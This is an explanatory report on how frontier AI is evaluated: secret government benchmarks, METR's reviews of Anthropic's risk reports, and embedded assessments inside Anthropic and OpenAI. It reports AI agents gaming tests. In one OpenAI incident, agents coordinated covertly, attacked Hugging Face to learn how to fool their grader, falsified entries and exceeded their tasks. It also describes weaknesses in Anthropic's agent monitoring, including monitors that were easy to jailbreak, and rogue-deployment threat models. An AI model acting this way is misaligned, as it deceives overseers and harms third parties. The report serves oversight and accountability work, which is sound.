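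Changing the tests can also change the result. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a model four months newer than GPT-5. But on seven of the eight tests both Chinese models took, GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of DeepSeek V4. On the eighth, CTF-Archive, it scored seven points higher, which explains some of the difference. CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws. The apparent progress from eight months behind to six may partly reflect the change in tests.

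A combined score can even rest on a single test. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) based its overall hacking score for Moonshot's next model entirely on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. The institutes warned that this made the score's uncertainty interval wider than for other models. The interval reflects the small number of tasks, but not the differences in performance between branches of hacking. The institutes also ran the 32-step attack on a corporate network, in which Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5.

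### What private evaluators lose by keeping questions secret

Private evaluators hide their questions for the same reason CAISI does. Truong and colleagues compare this with economic models of contracts, in which hiding how an employer weights different measures of performance can lead employees to spread their effort more evenly. Secrecy can also backfire in these models, particularly when the test setter misjudges what test takers believe about the test.

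Outsiders can't look for mistakes in a secret test by reading it, as they can with a public one, so they have to trust that the answer key is right, that the questions cover the skill named in the title, and that the tasks don't favour one developer. CAISI said in May that it would publish a detailed description of PortBench, but its 21-page report in July described the test in two sentences. Readers know that it involves rewriting command-line programs, but not which programs or languages it uses, or how many tasks it contains.

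A private evaluator may also depend on the companies it ranks. Scale AI, for example, sells training data to AI developers and runs secret tests of their models. Truong and colleagues worry that the data it sells could resemble the tasks in its tests, which would give its customers an advantage even if nobody leaked a question.

FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, showed how damaging an undisclosed relationship can be. OpenAI had funded the test and could see many of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score, and faced public criticism the following month. OpenAI had agreed informally not to train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it did. But mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying, and readers had treated the test as independent of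 OpenAI. Earlier disclosure would have let readers judge the score for themselves.

Each use of a secret question also risks exposing it. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send every question to the developer's servers or to a cloud provider, where someone could record it. CAISI avoided this problem with DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 by running them on its own servers. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so if any PortBench tasks leaked during testing, they could have helped later American models but not the Chinese ones. There is no evidence that this happened. ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks carry a similar risk. CAISI says a few third parties may have seen them, though it also calls the set uncontaminated.

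Private evaluators who focus on the leading American models can rarely run those models on their own servers. They need the developer to promise not to store the questions, as UK AISI asks developers to do, and they usually can't check whether the developer has kept that promise.

### Letting outsiders check secret tests

Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions private but making the test's design public. An evaluator would publish what the test is meant to measure, how answers are scored, and the evidence that the scores measure what the evaluator claims. For the SAT, the American university admissions exam, the College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes the test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outside specialists also review how individual questions perform. NIST has long tested face recognition software similarly, keeping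 the test images hidden and publishing detailed reports on errors, including how they differ between demographic groups.

Publishing a test's design doesn't reveal wrong answers in its hidden answer key, so someone outside the organisation also needs to see the questions. An inspector could sign a confidentiality agreement, check a random sample for errors and bias, and publish an overall judgement. The inspector shouldn't work for any of the developers or sell them training data. Each additional reader could leak questions, but letting a few people read a sample on the evaluator's premises is much less risky than sending the whole test to a company's servers every time it releases a model.

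Partial release, in which the evaluator publishes a random half of the questions and keeps the rest secret, gives outsiders some evidence without an inspector. Readers can check the published half for mistakes, and because it was chosen at random, it should be representative of the rest. Comparing scores on the two halves also tests for contamination, since a model trained on the published questions should do better on them than on the hidden ones. This comparison needs many questions. With 200 in each half and scores around 80%, a difference of less than about 8 points could easily be due to chance.

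Evaluators need to replace hidden questions regularly, because even questions that stay secret become less reliable after being used on dozens of models. Truong and colleagues recommend rotating the questions, generating new ones and limiting how often any developer encounters them. The evaluator can then publish the retired questions so that outsiders can at least check old results. Replacing short questions is affordable, but replacing tasks that take experts days to write is expensive. The new questions must also be about as hard as the old ones, or scores from different years will not be comparable.

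Private evaluators could usefully inspect the government's tests as well as run their own. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to check the NSA's classified benchmark. PortBench, however, is not classified, and an organisation such as METR has the programmers to review it. CAISI could give a few of those programmers access for a week and publish their findings. That would do more to settle the dispute over DeepSeek V4 than a secret test from another organisation, which readers would also have to take on trust.

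## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR reads material the public can't see and publishes a judgement of Anthropic's safety arguments. It could do the same for CAISI's secret tests. METR's *Updates* list five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. These reviews are the most developed voluntary audit of a frontier developer so far, although METR mostly checks whether an argument is sound, since there is no agreed standard to check it against.

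### What a risk report argues

A risk report is a developer's account of how much danger it thinks its models pose at a given date, and why. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers the dangers of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that would affect most of what the model does. It expects its safeguards to prevent most of the harm that remains possible. Another claim is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.

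A reviewer asks whether the evidence supports each claim, and whether the claims together support the conclusion. For example, Anthropic gives four arguments for its claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". They draw on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports at most "unlikely", so the stronger claim depends on how they combine.

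To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose experience with earlier models puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and each of the other three arguments halves the odds. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 32, or about 3%. But if all three would fail for the same reason, for example because misaligned models recognise tests and behave well in them, they count as one argument and the odds fall only to 1 to 8, or about 11%. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

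Reviewers also see passages that Anthropic has removed from the public version, and they can ask for more. Anthropic may then redact the review as well as the report, so METR publishes a statement with each recent review on whether the company cut anything and whether the cuts mattered to the conclusions. METR can accept a company's conclusion and still reject the argument for it, as it did in October 2026.

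### From one report to four companies

METR's first review covered sabotage risk, the risk that a model takes harmful actions on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged this risk very low but not fully negligible for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. They wrote the report as practice for requirements that Anthropic's safety framework might later impose.

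For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see exactly what the public would miss. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment, but noted that it had critiqued the company's case about the risk rather than building its own. A reviewer in this role can find a bad argument but may overlook a danger the company never mentions, so the hardest claim for it to check is that Anthropic has thought of enough dangers.

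The next review, in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) saw five passages that were missing from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It also used its own evidence, including time horizons for several Claude models and early results from its unreleased evaluations. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions. The same happened with METR's next review, in May. These revisions suggest that the exchange with METR improved the reports, though Anthropic may have had other reasons to revise them.

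Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR's May review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), said, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR was reviewing the updated version, so Anthropic's revisions had not solved the problem. The risk may still have been very low, but the report alone gave readers no good reason to believe it.

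By then METR had also run its own pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, which it describes in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR tested internal models, with access to their written reasoning, and studied unpublished evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. It wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without the company's knowledge or permission, and divided the problem into means, motive and opportunity.

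METR concluded that agents at all four companies plausibly had all three, at least for a minimal rogue deployment. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the weaknesses a METR tester found at Anthropic included very broad permissions for agents, some cloud jobs that ran outside the monitoring system, and monitors that were trivial to jailbreak. But the models were "comically bad" at important parts of the process, so they could not yet do meaningful damage.

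This assessment covered internal use, which pre-release tests leave out, but the companies kept some control over publication. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which unpublished evidence it could publish, according to a METR thread reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR says that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

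URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a machine-made summary that deserves some caution, lists two further limits. METR left out indirect ways AI could undermine human control, and a company could withdraw from the exercise without public notice. Silent withdrawals could make the industry look safer than it is, because the companies with the worst results would have the most reason to withdraw.

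### The review of 20 October 2026

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR had much less material for this review than in the spring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. METR made small changes to wording and method after hearing from the company, but did not change its conclusions.

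The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

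Someone who read only the public report would have reached the same rating, but would probably have trusted the safeguards more. A careful reader would have had some warning, because Anthropic had raised its own estimate and made two embarrassing disclosures, which the newsletter writer thezvi highlights in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one case, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources with nobody monitoring them. In the other, Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. But a reader could not have known that the unpublished examples made the monitoring look even worse.

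The reason for a low rating affects how long the rating will last. As a simplification, suppose a catastrophe requires three things: the model is misaligned, it is capable enough to do the damage, and the safeguards fail. Call their probabilities a, c and f, each conditional on the ones before it, so that the risk is a × c × f. The following numbers are invented.

| Why the risk is low | a | c | f | Risk now | Risk if c rises to 0.5 |
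|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak capabilities | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 5% |
| Good alignment and safeguards | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The two companies in the table could honestly publish the same rating today. The first would face fifty times the risk once its models became capable enough, while the second has already passed that point. METR thinks Anthropic is closer to the first. METR's review appeared 97 days after the report's cutoff date, and if time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would have grown by about 85% in that time. METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, a month before the review came out.

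The withheld examples also point to a general problem with redacted reports. A company has good reason to hide the details of a monitoring failure, since an attacker could exploit them. But if it removes failures more often than successes, the public version will look better than the internal one, even if nobody intends to mislead. An outside reviewer who reads both versions can correct for this, but the public still has to trust METR's description of what the examples showed.

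On 5 November METR published a review of another section of the same report. The report's public and internal versions again differed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares their estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the internal version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

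The public wording was accurate as a central estimate, but it did not show how close the figure was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had far more access for this review than for the October one, as part of a longer assessment of research at Anthropic.

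The two autumn reviews covered misalignment and automated research, but not the report's section on chemical and biological weapons, which The Next Web considers the most serious part of the document. That section concerns filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this itself, but an outside review can easily miss the part that most needs scrutiny if the company and the reviewer agree on the scope in advance.

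### How much assurance the reviews give

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The scale is similar to the distinction financial auditors make between a quick review of a company's accounts and a full audit.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2, which they propose as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and at AAL-4 an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither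 of these two levels is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

The October review fits AAL-1, because Jurkovic and colleagues could compare Anthropic's claims with the evidence in the internal report but could not have discovered anything Anthropic had left out of it. The March review is also closest to AAL-1, although METR's own measurements and its questions to the company made it somewhat less dependent on Anthropic's account. The assessment of four companies comes closer to AAL-2, because METR ran its own tests and examined how the companies controlled their agents.

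METR's access has therefore not improved steadily. It was shallower for the October review than in the spring of 2026, then deeper again in November. In a June progress report, METR (2026) says its broad access in the spring let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It also argues that, for misalignment, periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than assessing one model at its release.

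Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. METR's October verdict rested on limited capabilities, so a much more capable new model would be an obvious reason to withdraw the verdict.

METR's contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* included its president, Chris Painter, but METR would not look good if readers applied the paper's recommendations strictly. The paper calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors.

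### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers over the bank, whereas METR's staff, in Gyges's view, are too close to Anthropic, too few, and present only as long as the company wants them there.

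METR has disclosed some of the personal ties itself, saying that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to decline work on Anthropic if it followed the independence rules for accountants. He suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. Such a review would settle part of the dispute at little expense.

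*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. The officials' complaint is in tension with the White House's preference for letting the industry police itself, because the companies' own staff are closer to them than any outside evaluator.

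METR replied that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. This rules out a conflict from the board seat during the investigation, unless the couple already expected the appointment. Companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluate models. These points explain the ties and are a good reason not to ban former employees altogether, but they don't justify letting someone review a former employer's work straight away. METR would lose some expertise during a cooling-off period, but the affected staff could work on other companies.

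The argument about money is less clear-cut. METR states that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to their models and free tokens to use them. Gyges objects that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. METR would gain nothing by pleasing Anthropic if it could easily buy the same tokens elsewhere, but only Anthropic can provide access to an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's need for access makes the operational part of this standard hard to meet.

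Gyges also traces donations. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the organisation from which METR split off. More recently, a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If the RAND money is part of that total, it makes up about a seventh. An indirect donor has much less influence than a paying client, so this is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest than METR's dependence on access.

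One of these connections involves Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky and three others wrote the pilot sabotage report that METR examined in its first review, in October 2025. Readers who knew about the connection could have taken it into account, though it does not show that METR went easy on the report.

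METR's record is evidence of its independence from Anthropic. It found one argument inadequate in May, severely criticised another in October, and suggested in November that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold. A reviewer anxious to please Anthropic would probably have softened at least one of these judgements. But METR also accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in its first review and in both autumn reviews. It has not yet had to tell the company that a model was too dangerous to keep using, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

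METR's small staff is a bigger constraint for some jobs than for others. METR has about 35 employees, and Gyges doubts that more than a few of them evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. Three people were enough to find important weaknesses in a written argument, but they could not have monitored what Anthropic's models were doing across the company each day, as Amodei's comparison with bank supervision would require.

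A company can also end the arrangement at any time. Of the 15 evaluation reports on METR's list, 12 were produced in partnership with developers, and the three without any company involvement all concerned Chinese models. If METR lost its access, it could still test Anthropic's public models but could not compare the internal and public versions of a risk report. Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's findings under a new access agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic still decides which information is sensitive enough to redact, and the agreement gives METR no power to make the company act on the findings.

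## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A reviewer who works from a company's documents can test the argument in them but depends on the company for the facts. An embedded assessment reduces that dependence by giving outside evaluators employee-like access to the company's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI governance research group GovAI, makes the fullest case for this approach.

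### What tests of a finished model miss

A model can pick up a bad tendency during training and show no sign of it at the end. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which mentioned the possibility of being tested in 2% of samples early in one stage of training and in over 20% later. Someone who tests only the finished model sees only the final figure. If it is low, they can't tell from that figure whether the tendency never arose or the model stopped expressing it in words.

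Anthropic has shown that its own tests can miss a harmful tendency in a model. It deliberately trained a model to seek high scores by any means. The model readily joined a simulated attack on another company, but Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment.

The danger from internal use also depends on things outside the model, such as which systems it can reach and whether anyone reviews its work. A company could build a copy of its internal systems for remote testers, but the testers would struggle to check that the copy was accurate, and the original keeps changing. Some models never reach outside testers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so no pre-release test would have covered it.

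### Three weeks at Anthropic

The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026. David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its internal AI agents, to find out whether a misaligned agent could get away with something forbidden (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the systems and made staff available for questions throughout.

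Rein found several weaknesses that were new to Anthropic. The company fixed one within 24 hours and later patched some of the others. Rein suspected that another 5 to 20 basic flaws remained. But METR judged that none of the discoveries severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

Rein concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch a highly misaligned model within days or weeks, but was much less likely to catch any particular attack. For example, if monitors had a 20% chance of catching each attack (an invented figure), a model that made ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of being caught at least once, but about eight of the attempts would go undetected.

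Much of the reassurance came from the models' own limitations. Rein gave them 32 ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, half of them good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model scored 59%, or 19 out of 32. Random guessing would do at least that well about 19% of the time. A human specialist got about 90% on 12 of the same questions. Rein admitted that a substantial part of the confidence in the monitoring rested on "security by obscurity", since the agents didn't know how it worked. That protection would disappear if a later model learned the details, for instance because Anthropic had trained it on the relevant code.

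One person working for three weeks could examine only part of the system. METR's public account does not mention any test of whether staff reviewed alarms quickly enough to prevent harm. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, some METR staff saw a redacted version, and the detailed findings did not become public until May. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, so Rein's findings describe an earlier version of the system.

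### Six days at OpenAI

The second assessment followed an accident in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and intended them to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

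METR had just proposed that outsiders investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, including the "motives" behind them, as The Decoder reported. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed that two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, would answer seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the last question, whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour.

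The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. Until the third visit, they thought the name of an agent that was coordinating much of the work referred to a phase of a project, and they would have published that mistake if they had stopped after two days.

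The investigators' most useful conclusion was that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could deceive the grader. OpenAI had first reported that they did it to steal the test answers. The difference matters because an organised effort to mislead the grader is closer than ordinary cheating to what people fear from a model that resists oversight. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small experiment.

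The investigators could not question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not retrieve it themselves. They also had far more material than three people could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and made errors that went unnoticed for some time.

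The agreed questions left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent a repeat. They also left out similar message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and a breach of OpenAI's own systems that continued after the period under review. The report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it does not show that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

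OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over a hundred in the private report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators stand by their conclusions but admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

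### From pledges to pilots

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei committed Anthropic on 12 September to hosting outside evaluators permanently. They would get desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

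Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. The partnership illustrates the funding problem, because Accenture will be judging a company with which it shares a large investment. On 15 October Anthropic said that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio is also working as an evaluator, and Anthropic is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

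OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the research nonprofit Transluce, describes six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

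This is substantial work, but it is less than Altman promised. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Under the pilot, evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Unlike an employee, an evaluator who wants to follow a lead into an unexpected system must first persuade OpenAI that it is relevant.

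The difference has already caused trouble. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo may therefore be unable to say whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect them doing so. If the pilots began when the organisations announced them, Transluce's will finish in late December and Apollo's in mid-March.

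### Which arrangements make findings trustworthy

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven choices. The table sets their recommendations beside the two completed pilots.

| Choice | Recommendation | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, July and August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | At least monitoring, restrictions on agents, and alignment | Part of monitoring and security | Seven questions about agents' behaviour |
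| Access | Equal to internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers | Substantial, to relevant systems and staff | Data on request, nine researchers, no use of the main model |
| Duration | Continuous | Three weeks | Six days |
| Timing | Continuous, with extra investigations after incidents | One-off | After an incident |
| Terms | Agreed in advance, protecting access, independence and legal position | Some METR staff saw only a redacted report | No payment, but free computing credits; broad redaction rights |
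| Disclosure | Detailed public report at least every quarter | Findings within a wider report in May | Detailed report in August |
| Escalation | Senior safety employee, then the board | No formal route described | Private reports to OpenAI |

An evaluator's access has the greatest effect on whether a finding is true. OpenAI's first set of transcripts came from a search for signs of an attack, so the set could not show how common the behaviour was among agents that used the message board. Companies will not always know which data matter, even when they are trying to help. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies should grant every relevant request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluator that reason.

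Readers also need to know that the company did not shape the published version. The paper recommends that evaluators keep editorial control, and that companies be able to redact secrets but not findings that merely embarrass them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports an agreement along these lines, under which Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, which would tell readers that something is missing but not what it is.

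Charnock and colleagues want companies to guarantee that they will not block publication, though they also consider exit clauses, which let a company withdraw before the report is published. Such clauses might persuade more companies to take part, but they can suppress bad news. Suppose three out of ten assessments find a serious problem and companies withdraw from two of those three. Readers would see eight reports, one of them bad, and might conclude that 12.5% of assessments found a serious problem instead of 30%. Publishing the purpose and dates of every assessment, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, would at least reveal that two reports were missing.

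Timing can similarly bias the evidence, because a company that chooses when to invite evaluators may pick a time when it expects a good result. Duration matters more for how long a finding stays true. Escalation has little effect on whether a finding is correct, but a correct finding is of little use if it never gets past the team whose work the evaluator criticised.

### Evidence, secrets and familiarity

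Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the most basic objection in its title. An evaluator can have a desk and a laptop for months and still not establish anything. The investigators at OpenAI had over a million message-board entries, and their AI assistants wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to interpret.

One remedy is to decide in advance what the evidence should show. In its pilot, Apollo tests four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. A single clear attempt during internal use would refute the third claim. Confirming it is much harder, because a random sample of 3,000 sessions could contain no attempts even if the true rate were one in a thousand, or 1,000 attempts in a million sessions. Access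 lets Apollo draw such a sample, but the strength of the conclusion still depends on the sample's size and on how reliably Apollo can recognise an attempt.

Companies have reason to worry that embedded evaluators may overhear conversations or learn unwritten techniques that a competitor would value. But remote access to the same material would mean sending credentials over the internet to an organisation whose security may be weaker. A company can log what evaluators open, stop them from taking copies away and require them to use its devices. It can also require a waiting period before they join a competitor, which would make them less of a risk in this respect than employees who are free to leave for a rival. Apollo Research adds that an outsider can inspect sensitive training records and publish only the conclusion.

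Legal risk is harder to avoid. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could order the same for an embedded evaluator's notes. A company that lets evaluators in could therefore create evidence against itself that a competitor who refuses them would not have. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept this, because assessments are meant to find problems. That is a good argument from the public's point of view, but it gives a cautious company lawyer no reason to recommend volunteering.

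Evaluators may also come to see things as their hosts do, because they share offices with the people they assess and need their help every day. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, or having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. Rotation would slow the work, because each replacement would have to learn the company's systems. Review by colleagues takes less time, but works only if the host lets them see the evidence. In the March pilot, even some of Rein's METR colleagues could see only a redacted report.

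Evaluators also learn a great deal from staff, so employees need to feel able to talk to them. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves when evaluators are present, or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. OpenAI must confirm what employees tell Apollo, which could make this worse because the company would learn what was said and might be able to guess who said it. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the pilot's conditions unacceptable. A clear written statement of what staff may tell evaluators, with protection for anyone who follows it, would let OpenAI enforce its rules on secrets without leaving employees to guess the limits.

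### Guests and resident inspectors

All these arrangements depend on the company's goodwill. In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a top British testing institute and had promised "wide-ranging access" to the group that had investigated OpenAI. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but a company that can choose its examiners can also avoid the ones it expects to be difficult. Public pledges make it embarrassing for a company to withdraw access entirely, but they do much less to stop it from gradually narrowing access, which outsiders may never hear about.

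Banks and nuclear power stations have less choice about admitting inspectors, because the law gives inspectors the right to be on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently on site at those with assets above $500 billion.

Nuclear and bank regulators also have rules to keep inspectors from growing too close to the institutions they inspect. The nuclear regulator rotates its inspectors, and certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from an institution they supervised. Inspections under law can still give the host some say. Countries that accept international nuclear inspections, for example, can object to individual inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets.

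AI companies could copy the permanent presence, the rotation and the waiting period without any new law. Legal authority is harder to reproduce by contract, because the company can let the contract expire. Bank and nuclear inspectors also have detailed rules for judging what they find, which embedded AI evaluators lack. Giving the evaluators legal powers now would secure their access, but they would still have to work out how much monitoring is enough.

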